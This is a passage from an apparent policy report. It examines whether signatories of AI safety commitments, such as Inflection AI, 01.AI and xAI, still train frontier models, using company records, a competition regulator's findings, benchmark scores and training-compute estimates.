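|---|---|
| Seoul (20) | 5 points |
| White House (16) | 6.25 points |
| Paris Call (10) | 10 points |
| First White House round (7) | 14 points |
| Accord (6) | 17 points |

Several of these results change if a single doubtful or borderline case is counted differently. xAI signed only part of the EU code, and excluding it lowers the carry-over rate from Seoul from 45% to 40%. The Dutch copy of the Paris Call omits Sakana AI. Using that copy, four of nine names (44%) would be newcomers instead of five of ten, but the carry-over rate would still be 25% because Sakana AI was never on the Seoul list.

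Nvidia matters even more for the Accord because it joined the Seoul list only in February 2025. Measured against the original sixteen Seoul companies, the Accord has one newcomer out of six (17%) instead of none. Its carry-over rate hardly changes, at five of sixteen (31%).

A trend line through the first four carry-over rates in the results table (62.5%, 45%, 30% and 25%, in date order) would be misleading. The first rate starts from the White House list and the others from the Seoul list, and the last two could not have exceeded 30% and 50% respectively. The Accord's rate also rises to 55% if only American companies count, which is above the EU code's 45%, so the rates would no longer fall at each step.

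## Company records: signatories that stopped frontier training

Inflection AI joined the Seoul list two months after almost all of its original team had moved to Microsoft. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, joined the same list one month after its founder ruled out training very large models. The official lists record neither change. The evidence comes from company announcements, interviews with executives and, for Inflection, an investigation by the British competition regulator.

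### Inflection before the Microsoft deal

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, Simonyan was a prominent researcher, and Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. In May 2023 they released Pi, a free chatbot designed as a friendly companion.

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 in a round led by Microsoft, according to Hays (2024) in *Inflection's CEO talks about rebuilding a startup*. OODA Loop's *Inflection AI reveals new team and plan to embed emotional AI* (2024) put its total funding at $1.525 billion. Inflection worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what it called "one of the largest computing clusters in the world".

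Inflection AI ended *Inflection-2*, the announcement of its second big model, by inviting engineers to join "as we scale 100x from here". On 7 March 2024 the company released Inflection-2.5 and claimed that it nearly matched GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that, if the claim held up, Inflection-2.5 was in the same class as GPT-4 and the best models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI.

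Inflection was therefore at or near the frontier in early March 2024. Twelve days after the release, it announced that two of its three founders were leaving. Hoffman and Suleyman had already discussed the start-up's uncertain future in autumn 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025).

### How the licence-and-hire deal worked

Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024), published on 19 March, presented the change as a turn towards business customers. Suleyman and Simonyan would start a division called Microsoft AI, and Sean White, a technology executive who had worked at Mozilla and Nokia, would run Inflection.

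Microsoft announced that "several members" of Inflection's team would also join it, Fortune (2024) reported that day. OODA Loop put the number at about 70. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, later concluded that Microsoft had hired almost all of the team. Microsoft's phrase wasn't exactly false, but it greatly understated how many people Inflection had lost.

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares and gets the whole company, including its staff, property and debts. In a licence-and-hire deal, the larger company offers jobs to the start-up's people and pays the start-up for permission to use its technology. The start-up continues to exist, with its own name and owners. CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the agreements that accompanied the job offers:

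- Microsoft paid for a licence to Inflection's intellectual property. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection kept its technology and could license it to others.
- Microsoft made a payment in return for which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- For a transition period, Microsoft would lend some of the former employees back to Inflection as technical support.

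The loan of engineers suggests that the company had little capacity left. A company that needs its former staff to help run its existing systems is unlikely to be training a new frontier model.

Press reports put the price of the deal at about $650 million. The CMA removed the figures from its published decision. Mascarenhas and Holmes report in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup's Investors* that Inflection told its investors they would get all their money back. That probably made it easier for the investors to accept a deal in which the people they had backed went to work for another company.

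Microsoft told the CMA that it saw no point in buying the whole company because it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand. Fortune explained the decision differently, saying that regulators would certainly have challenged an acquisition. Both explanations may be right.

### What the competition authorities found

The CMA opened a formal inquiry on 16 July 2024 and first had to decide whether there was a merger. British merger law applies to "enterprises", which it defines by their activities, so Inflection's survival as a separate legal company did not rule out a merger.

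Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people. It said that each employee had chosen to resign, that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting, and that the licence was meant to let the recruits use their knowledge without a lawsuit. It also said that Inflection still owned Pi and could use it as it wished.

The CMA accepted that a company can hire a competitor's staff without a merger taking place, but thought this case was different because Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how and established projects, which could continue Inflection's work on consumer AI straight away. Microsoft would not have gained this by hiring the same number of engineers one at a time. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said that because of the transfer of employees and the other arrangements, "two enterprises are no longer distinct" (MSPoweruser, *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's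 hire of Inflection top AI minds*).

The CMA also concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's capabilities for developing foundation models and chatbots. A foundation model is trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. This finding is the best evidence that Inflection's original frontier programme left the company in March 2024, because the CMA had internal documents from both companies and, unlike them, had no commercial interest in the deal. However, it cut many details from the public version of its findings, so outsiders can't check all of its reasoning.

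The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September because it did not expect much harm to competition. Pi had a very small share of British chatbot use and had struggled to keep its users. Rivals did not see its emotional style as a serious threat and could have copied it if customers had started to care about it.

White told Hays that by December 2024 the European Union and Germany had also closed their inquiries, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was still investigating. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* cites a June 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid a review. The FTC does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

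### A new team signs in Seoul

The British government listed Inflection among the Seoul signatories on 21 May 2024, a day after the company introduced its new management. White (2024) claimed in *Redefining the Future of AI* that Inflection's language model was among the five most capable in the world.

That may have been a fair description of Inflection-2.5, but most of the people who had trained it now worked for Microsoft. White later acknowledged to Hays that he could not "take credit for this amazing frontier model". One of Hays's sources had described the company after the deal as White and the chief legal officer staring at each other.

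Inflection's signature in May 2024 was not necessarily meaningless. White had money left from the 2023 round and might still have hoped to build another leading model. Inflection had also joined the White House and Bletchley agreements, so its absence from the next list would have attracted attention. But although the company had a strong model at the time, hardly anyone there knew how to build the next one.

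### Whether Inflection stopped training

Inflection introduced its product Inflection 3.0 in October 2024. The launch is poor evidence of frontier training, even though the version number suggests a new generation of models. *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise* (White, 2024) describes Inflection 3.0 as a "system" for large businesses and does not mention any new model that Inflection had trained from scratch. It covers Intel's chips, data security and customers' ownership of their fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means adjusting an existing model for a particular use, and it costs far less than training one from scratch.

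The company seemed to be short of computing power. In August it had announced a limit on how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the load on its GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

Five months after the 3.0 launch, Inflection's technology chief, Vibhu Mittal, gave a fuller account in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* (Mittal, 2025). GPUs were the company's largest expense, he wrote, so it withdrew Pi from WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal to save money. The savings were disappointing because many loyal users moved to Pi's own apps and discovered that they could talk to it, and people say more when they talk than when they type.

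Inflection then bought two small companies, BoostKPI and Jelled.AI, partly for their staff. Once the team had grown, Mittal wrote, "we resumed training pipelines", referring to smaller models for businesses. "Resumed" implies that training had stopped, though he didn't say for how long. A new family of models was in its final stages of fine-tuning and testing.

In Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, the interviewer pointed out that White had told others Inflection was no longer focused on next-generation frontier models. White replied that the company was still making new models, some with more parameters than its earlier ones. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

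This can still be consistent with Mittal's emphasis on small, cheap models, because the new models were "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. Such a model can have more parameters in total and still cost less to run.

But White did not withdraw his earlier statement. He told Tech Brew that if others wanted to build systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs, "we're not going to go into that race". He called the pursuit of human-level AI a distraction for the company.

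Inflection was therefore training models in early 2025, but White had ruled out training at frontier scale, so Inflection is a dormant signatory. It would be classified differently, at least for 2025, if the criterion were whether a company trains its own models.

White's admission is more credible than his claim about the top five, because a chief executive has little to gain from telling customers and recruits that the company has stopped competing at the frontier. Mittal recalled that job applicants wanted to know how many GPUs Inflection had before accepting an offer. But White was describing a business plan, which the company could have changed later without telling anyone.

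In the same interview, White called Inflection "one of the seven companies" leading the development of frontier models. He probably meant the first White House list, which named seven companies. If so, he was using Inflection's place on a 2023 list as a credential in 2025, after the company had stopped the frontier training that earned it that place.

A signatory that has stopped frontier training may still have commitments to meet. If the threshold in the July 2023 White House commitments is the frontier on the day of signing, one of Inflection's 2025 models could have been capable enough to require red-teaming and a public report. The Seoul commitments probably would not have covered the same model.

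By 2026 Inflection had turned back to consumers. In July it launched Pi Journeys, which is meant to help people through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers. Inflection AI (2026) said Pi runs on "custom fine-tuned models" but did not identify the base models. They may be Inflection's own, since the company's *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence* mentions using its proprietary models in research on distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

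The same page refers to the company's "legacy as one of the original frontier LLM creators", which reads like a description of past work. Neither page announces a new large model. Inflection may be training models it hasn't disclosed, but nothing suggests that it has re-entered the race that White declined to join.

### Adept, which was never on a list

Adept, a San Francisco start-up, also stopped training large models in 2024, but it had not joined the White House or Seoul commitments. It built AI agents that carry out office tasks by operating ordinary software. The company raised $350 million in March 2023, about a quarter of what Inflection raised that year.

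Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported that Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders in June 2024. As with Inflection, the first description understated the size of the move. GeekWire first wrote that "a few other employees" would join the co-founders, then added Amazon's statement that around 20 people would remain at Adept, which had about 100 employees on LinkedIn.

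Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology and models, and to some of its data. In a memo to staff, the Amazon executive Rohit Prasad called the models "state-of-the-art", but he had just arranged to license them, so his assessment was not independent. It is unclear how close Adept ever came to the frontier.

Adept said it had wanted to build both "useful general intelligence" and a product for businesses, but that continuing would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models. It decided to concentrate on agents, using the models it already had. *Amazon Onboards Adept* reports that the start-up had explored a sale to several companies, including Meta.

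Adept's statement is good evidence that the company had stopped developing new foundation models for the time being, because it described a plan the company was abandoning and explained the cost. It can't show that Adept would have succeeded if it had continued.

The CMA published a report on Inflection, but no competition authority appears to have published findings on the Adept deal. Most of what is known about that deal comes from the two companies involved.

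*Amazon Boosted by Covariant* describes four similar deals: Microsoft's with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and the robotics start-up Covariant, and Google's with the chatbot company Character.AI. Only Inflection is on the White House or Seoul list, so a study of these deals that started from the lists would miss the other three.

### 01.AI, which joined after cutting back

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google in China, founded 01.AI in Beijing. In early 2025 TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025) ranked it among the country's six leading AI start-ups. By then it was already withdrawing from the most expensive part of the work:

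| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2024 | 01.AI tells its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it is reassigning them |
| Late December 2024 | Alibaba offers jobs to members of both teams |
| 2 January 2025 | 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud announce a joint laboratory |
| 7 January 2025 | Lee rules out training any model larger than Yi-Lightning, 01.AI's 2024 model |
| 7 February 2025 | The British government adds 01.AI to the Seoul list |
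| 21 February 2025 | TechNode reports a restructuring and a shift to lightweight models |

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. A company without a pre-training team can still fine-tune models, but it will have trouble producing a new frontier model.

Accounts differ on how the staff left. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that 01.AI had laid off both teams completely, including staff in Silicon Valley. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cites sources who said Alibaba Cloud had agreed a price for about 60 pre-training staff. Lee called the rumours of a sale completely false.

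In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, Lee confirmed that some of 01.AI's specialists had joined the Alibaba-led laboratory and denied only that the company had sold them. The specialists' move matters much more than any sale price to the question of who trains frontier models.

Lee said 01.AI made this decision because only technology giants could afford to train the largest models, and a start-up that spent its money on more GPUs would not survive. Alibaba would train the very large models, and 01.AI would use them as "teachers" for smaller ones that it could sell to particular industries. He made the remark about Yi-Lightning in the same interview, published one month before 01.AI appeared on the Seoul list.

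Two weeks after the listing, TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI unicorn 01.AI restructures to focus on AI video editing* (2025) reported that 01.AI was separating some of its businesses so that they could raise their own money. The company told 36Kr that it was expanding some projects and closing others according to demand.

Lee later told the South China Morning Post that 01.AI had embraced the open models of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, as its "primary bet". The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman probably not sleeping well* concluded that the company had given up training its own language models altogether. 01.AI therefore seems to have withdrawn in two stages, first limiting the size of its models in January and later switching to DeepSeek's.

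01.AI was probably no longer a frontier developer when it joined the Seoul list. The evidence is the loss of its pre-training specialists and Lee's own statement that competing with the largest models had become a job for Alibaba. One could argue that it still was a frontier developer, because Lee had capped the size of its models but not their quality, and small models were improving quickly.

01.AI was thus probably a dormant signatory from the day its name appeared. It may have agreed to the commitments before the update, or joined because they required very little of a company with smaller ambitions. Lee's interviews about the restructuring do not explain why 01.AI signed the pledge, and he does not appear to have discussed it in public.

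### Signatories with no frontier training to stop

Several other signatories have changed owners, leaders or strategy, but they did not stop frontier training because they had never done it. Scale AI, for example, signed the White House commitments in September 2023. In 2025, Meta bought a large stake in it and hired its chief executive. But Scale AI's main business was preparing data for other companies' models, and it was not known for training leading models itself.

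Stability AI restructured in 2024, changing its chief executive and bringing in new investors. Its image generators were among the best known in the world but were not general-purpose models, so the company does not belong in the same group as Inflection.

Among the sixteen White House signatories, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI all went through deals or restructurings, but only Inflection clearly stopped frontier training. Counting all three as departures could overstate the total.

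### Who inherits a pledge

Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments cover what happens to a company's promises if its staff and technology move elsewhere. The promises apply to the named company, so Inflection's stayed with Inflection and did not formally transfer to Microsoft. The gap mattered little in this case because Microsoft had made the same White House commitments in July 2023, so the staff who moved there came under Microsoft's own promises.

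The effect depends on where people go:

| Start-up | On either list when the staff moved? | New employer | New employer on either list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Yes, White House | Microsoft | Yes, White House |
| Adept | No | Amazon | Yes, both |
| 01.AI | No, joined Seoul soon afterwards | Alibaba | No |

The Adept deal may have strengthened the pledges, since it moved staff from a company that hadn't signed to one that had. 01.AI, which had signed, kept the smaller models, while its specialists in very large models went to a company that has never signed. A count of signatories would show no change for Adept and a gain of one for 01.AI, which is nearly the opposite of how the work moved.

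Inflection AI never claimed that its commitments lapsed with the change of management, though it described itself in late 2024 as having been "refounded" under White in March of that year. White attended a dinner on AI safety with other White House signatories that autumn, Inflection told FedScoop that its commitments remained, and the new management had itself joined the Seoul list.

The CMA examined what had happened to Inflection's activities and found that Microsoft was continuing at least some of them. A convener could keep track of signatories in the same way, and add a note to its list or invite the new employer to sign if it hadn't already. It would not need the CMA's legal powers, since the main facts of the Inflection deal were in the news within a day.

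Licensed technology is harder to track than staff who change companies, because both companies can use it. White told Tech Brew that Microsoft had to make a copy of what it licensed. Each company had to protect its own copy of any unreleased model weights, and neither had promised to supervise the other. If a start-up licensed its weights to a company outside the pledge, the start-up's promise would not cover that company's copy.

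A start-up's limits on risk could also disappear in such a deal. Under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its own safety framework, so engineers who change employers work under the new employer's limits, even if their old ones were stricter. This did not happen with Inflection or 01.AI because, according to METR, neither had published a framework.

A full merger raises a simpler version of the same problem. The buyer takes over the company's contracts, but a voluntary pledge is not a contract, so the buyer could ignore it or let it lapse. The White House handled one such case for the Accord by listing SpaceX in place of xAI.

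## Model releases: which signatories still train at the frontier

By late November 2026, four of the twenty companies on the Seoul list had recently released a model close to the best in the world: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI was also training very large models, but its latest release was well behind. Most of the others trailed by more or made only small models. There is too little public information about four companies to tell.

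Most companies never announce that they have stopped training frontier models, so the best evidence is usually the models they release. Inflection AI and 01.AI were easier to classify because their executives talked about cutting back.

### How to test a signatory

We first check whether each company has released a large general-purpose model in the past twelve months that it trained from scratch. If it has, we then assess how far that model was from the leading models.

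The first question is whether a release has a new "base model", the result of pre-training. Version numbers don't show this, because developers often reuse a base model for several releases, as *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) explains. Grok 4.7 had a new one, so it clearly passes. Other companies often don't say, so we have to infer the answer from how much better the new model is.

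The most convenient measure for the second question is an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine sets of tasks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one set, a model must change real open-source software, and it scores zero on a task if it fails any essential check.

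Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 65, on the 23 November copy of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. Below, a company counts as a frontier developer if one of its models scored within 20 points of that. The cut-off is arbitrary. A 10-point cut-off would exclude Meta, and a 30-point cut-off would add xAI.

Another test does support Meta's place at the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 1857 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 1866, a gap smaller than the margin of error of about 25 points on each score.

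The index uses mostly English text, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately. The index could therefore understate how capable the models are from Korean or Emirati companies that build mainly for their home markets.

Scores from different months may also not be comparable, because Artificial Analysis replaces its tests with harder ones. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave MiniMax's M3 model 44 points, 11 fewer than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By November the same model had 19 points. It hadn't become worse, but the tests had changed and stronger competitors had come out. MiniMax would have counted as a frontier developer under the 20-point rule in June, at least when compared with GPT-5.5.

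### The twenty signatories

The table is current as of 23 November 2026. "By" before a date means that Artificial Analysis had listed the model by then, so it may have been released earlier. If a company has several recent models, the table lists a leading one, which is not always the newest.

| Company | Large model | Released | Index score or training compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 65 | Frontier |
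| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 62 | Frontier |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 60 | Frontier |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 50 | Frontier |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 35 | Behind the frontier |
| Zhipu.ai | GLM-5.3 | By November 2026 | 32 | Behind the frontier |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | By November 2026 | 29 | Behind the frontier |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 26 | Behind the frontier |
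| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | By November 2026 | 12 | Behind the frontier |
| Cohere | Command A+ | By November 2026 | 6 | Behind the frontier |
| Amazon | Nova 2.0 Pro Preview | December 2025 | No current score | Probably behind the frontier |
| IBM | Granite 4.2 30B | By November 2026 | 6 | Not training at that scale |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-H1R-7B | By November 2026 | No current score | Not training at that scale |
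| Naver | HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B) | By November 2026 | No current score | Probably not training at that scale |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | About 10²⁵ operations | Not training at that scale |
| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning | 2024 | Just under 10²⁵ operations | Not training at that scale |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 (a small model) | December 2024 | No current score | Unknown |
| G42 | None listed | | | Unknown |
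| Magic | None listed | | | Unknown |
| Samsung Electronics | None listed | | | Unknown |

That makes four frontier developers, seven companies behind the frontier, five that do not train at that scale and four unknowns.

At least one company outside the roster, China's Moonshot AI, passes the same test, with a score of 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max missed the cut-off by two points. Both companies scored higher than Zhipu.ai and MiniMax, the two Chinese signatories that still release large models.

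### Training compute and the EU's threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while they train a model. Unlike a test score, it measures how much a company put into a model, so it bears more directly on whether the company is training at the scale of the leaders. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

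Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text, usually words or parts of words). Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same estimate.

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips would reach it in about 29 days if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

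The cost of training a model with 10²⁵ operations is large but no longer exceptional. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) associates 10²³ operations with training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At the same prices, 10²⁵ operations would cost tens of millions. This is consistent with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions to train. Epoch AI estimated that training the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

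Nine of the twenty signatories appear on Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10²⁵, which runs to mid-2025. These are the released models with the highest numerical estimate for each company:

| Company | Model | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes, but speculative |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
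| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Zhipu.ai | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 and 2.5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | No |

The figures for OpenAI and Google are probably too low to reflect what the companies could do by then. Epoch AI also lists later models from both, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gives no figures for them.

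Many of the compute figures are estimates. Few developers publish enough for Epoch AI to apply the formula, so it estimated some figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 relies partly on the same method, and an error of that size could put the model just below 10²⁵. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were under the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

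A company can now be well above the EU's legal threshold and still be far from the frontier. GPT-4, one of the White House's examples of a frontier model in July 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold then covered roughly the leading models. Less than two years later, Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. Based on the trend at the time, Epoch AI expected around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027.

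### xAI: larger models and a missing one

In February 2025, xAI released the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ operations.

| Date | Model | What is known of its size |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Grok-1 | 314 billion parameters |
| August 2024 | Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations |
| February 2025 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 3 trillion parameters |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 3 trillion parameters |
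| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion parameters |
| Not yet released | Grok 5 | 6 trillion parameters planned, perhaps 10 trillion |

SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025) reported that xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, its own supercomputer. xAI's later models were not always larger. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that xAI had trained a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model it was then offering to customers. The customer model must therefore have had roughly half a trillion parameters, far fewer than Grok 4. xAI may have offered a smaller model because it was cheaper to run.

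The company then released three models in under three months: Grok 4.5 in July, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, a coding start-up it had acquired. Elon Musk called Grok 4.5 comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) placed the company within single digits of first place in July. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* gives Grok 4.7's size as 2.1 trillion parameters.

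Grok 4.7 scored 35 in November, 30 points below the leader. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Musk said on 10 November that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 would not beat Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months.

Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 but had not been released by early December. Musk said in April that Colossus II, the newer supercomputer, was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He later said his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models.

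Most of this information comes from Musk, who missed his own deadline, so it warrants some caution. xAI is behind on results, but it is still doing frontier training. It produced a new base model in September, has two far larger ones in training, and is plainly trying to match the leaders' scale. A count based only on releases could wrongly suggest that it is pulling back.

Ownership of a supercomputer is also not enough to show who is training what. According to SpaceX's filings with the US securities regulator, Colossus II, which Musk's company built, also supplies computing power to Anthropic, another signatory, under agreements that cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips. That computing power helps Anthropic stay ahead of Musk's company.

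### The merger with SpaceX

xAI now goes by three names after two deals. Musk merged it with X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, in a deal worth $33 billion. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the combined value at $250 billion, citing people familiar with the deal.

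SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in June, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). In September, Open Magazine still called the White House Accord signatory "xAI", while the White House's December statement uses "SpaceX".

SpaceX had owned xAI for nearly eight months by the time of the Accord signing, so it did not inherit xAI's pledge through a later takeover. The September reports probably used the familiar old name, xAI, and the White House used the parent company's name in December.

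xAI made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, long before SpaceX bought it. If SpaceXAI is a subsidiary, as The Standard describes it, the company that made the commitments still exists under a new name and they have not lapsed. Deutscher writes that the business was "folded into SpaceX", which makes it less clear who is now bound by them. SpaceX does not appear to have clarified this.

xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceX should count as one signatory on all these lists, because the models, data centres and plans continued through each name change.

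### Mistral AI: a verdict that depends on the threshold

Mistral AI began with small models. Its first, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters, and anyone could download it. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the known training cost and a cloud company's price for computing time. Mistral Large 2, released that July, took roughly twice as many.

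Mistral released Mistral Large 3 on 2 December 2025. According to Artificial Analysis, the model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. The European Open Source AI Index wrote that it filled a gap for high-performance European models but did not set a new standard for openness. Its performance has since fallen well behind newer models, with a score of 9 in Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*.

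The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026. The model scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a big improvement on its predecessor. Every model with a higher score in the 4 November copy of the leaderboard came from an American or Chinese company, so Mistral was probably the leading developer outside the US and China. It was still 39 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 by the end of the month.

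Whether Mistral counts as a frontier developer depends on where the line is:

| Threshold | Mistral's result |
|---|---|
| A model above 10²⁵ operations | Passes, with Mistral Large 2 |
| A model above 10²⁶ operations | No model known to pass |
| Within 20 index points of the leader | Fails |
| Within 40 index points of the leader | Passes |

The right line depends on the reader's question. A European regulator who uses the first line would group Mistral with OpenAI. Someone who wants to know which companies could be first to build a dangerous new capability would use the second or third, which exclude Mistral.

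A model's total parameter count is a poor substitute for its training compute, because only the active parameters count in the formula. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters in total, but it would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. If Mistral used fewer, the model took less compute to train than Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. The same uncertainty applies to Mistral Large 4, whose trillion parameters do not by themselves put it above the EU's threshold.

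### Nvidia and Magic

Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers and also trains models. Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. One of Nvidia's next large models was a modified version of Meta's Llama, which would not qualify under a test that requires training from scratch. Nemotron 3 Ultra is again a large model of Nvidia's own design, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

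That model scored 12, and a newer, smaller one, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, scored 14. Epoch AI includes Nvidia among the seven developers known to have enough chips for large-scale training, so a lack of hardware can't explain these scores. Perhaps Nvidia sees little point in an expensive race against its own customers, and free models that run well on its chips may serve its business just as well. It trains large models but doesn't compete for the lead. That was probably also true when it joined the Seoul list, so it isn't a dormant signatory.

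Magic is much harder to judge. In August 2024 it described LTM-2-mini, a model that could take in 100 million tokens at once, or about ten million lines of code, and said it was training a larger version. Neither Artificial Analysis nor Epoch AI's list of models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP includes a model from Magic.

Magic might have stopped training at the frontier, or it might be training a model to keep for its own research, which would suit a company that aims to automate AI research. Outsiders can see that IBM's models are small, but they have no recent Magic model to examine, so Magic's status should be listed as "unknown". Epoch AI has the same difficulty, and its *Data on AI Models* explains that its charts can include only models with enough public information to make an estimate.

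### Companies that moved towards the frontier after signing

Amazon's model in July 2023 was Titan, and it has since built the Nova family. Artificial Analysis lists several Nova models without a current score, perhaps because it has not run its newest tests on them. A Nova preview from December 2025 is unlikely to match the leaders of November 2026, because Mistral Large 3, released the same week, now scores 9. Amazon is a more serious developer than when it signed, but it is probably still behind the leaders.

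Microsoft signed in 2023 mainly as OpenAI's partner and as a seller of AI products. Its Phi models are deliberately small. In August 2025 Microsoft AI, the division that took in most of Inflection's staff, began public testing of MAI-1-preview, a large model it had trained itself. That model is too old for the twelve-month test, and Artificial Analysis lists no successor. Epoch AI counts Microsoft among the companies with enough hardware to train at the frontier, so it is quite possible that Microsoft has a stronger unreleased model.

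The signatories that advanced most clearly were Chinese. Sixteen months after MiniMax joined the Seoul list, its M3 model tied with DeepSeek's V4 Pro as the best model with downloadable weights. Zhipu.ai, which Artificial Analysis calls Z AI, was within single digits of first place in July 2026. Both signatories had fallen back by November, but they were closer to the frontier in 2026 than Mistral, Nvidia or Cohere.

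Of the four companies that joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, MiniMax's models improved, 01.AI withdrew from frontier training, Nvidia continued to train models below the top level, and Magic stopped making its work public.

### Signatories that never trained at that scale

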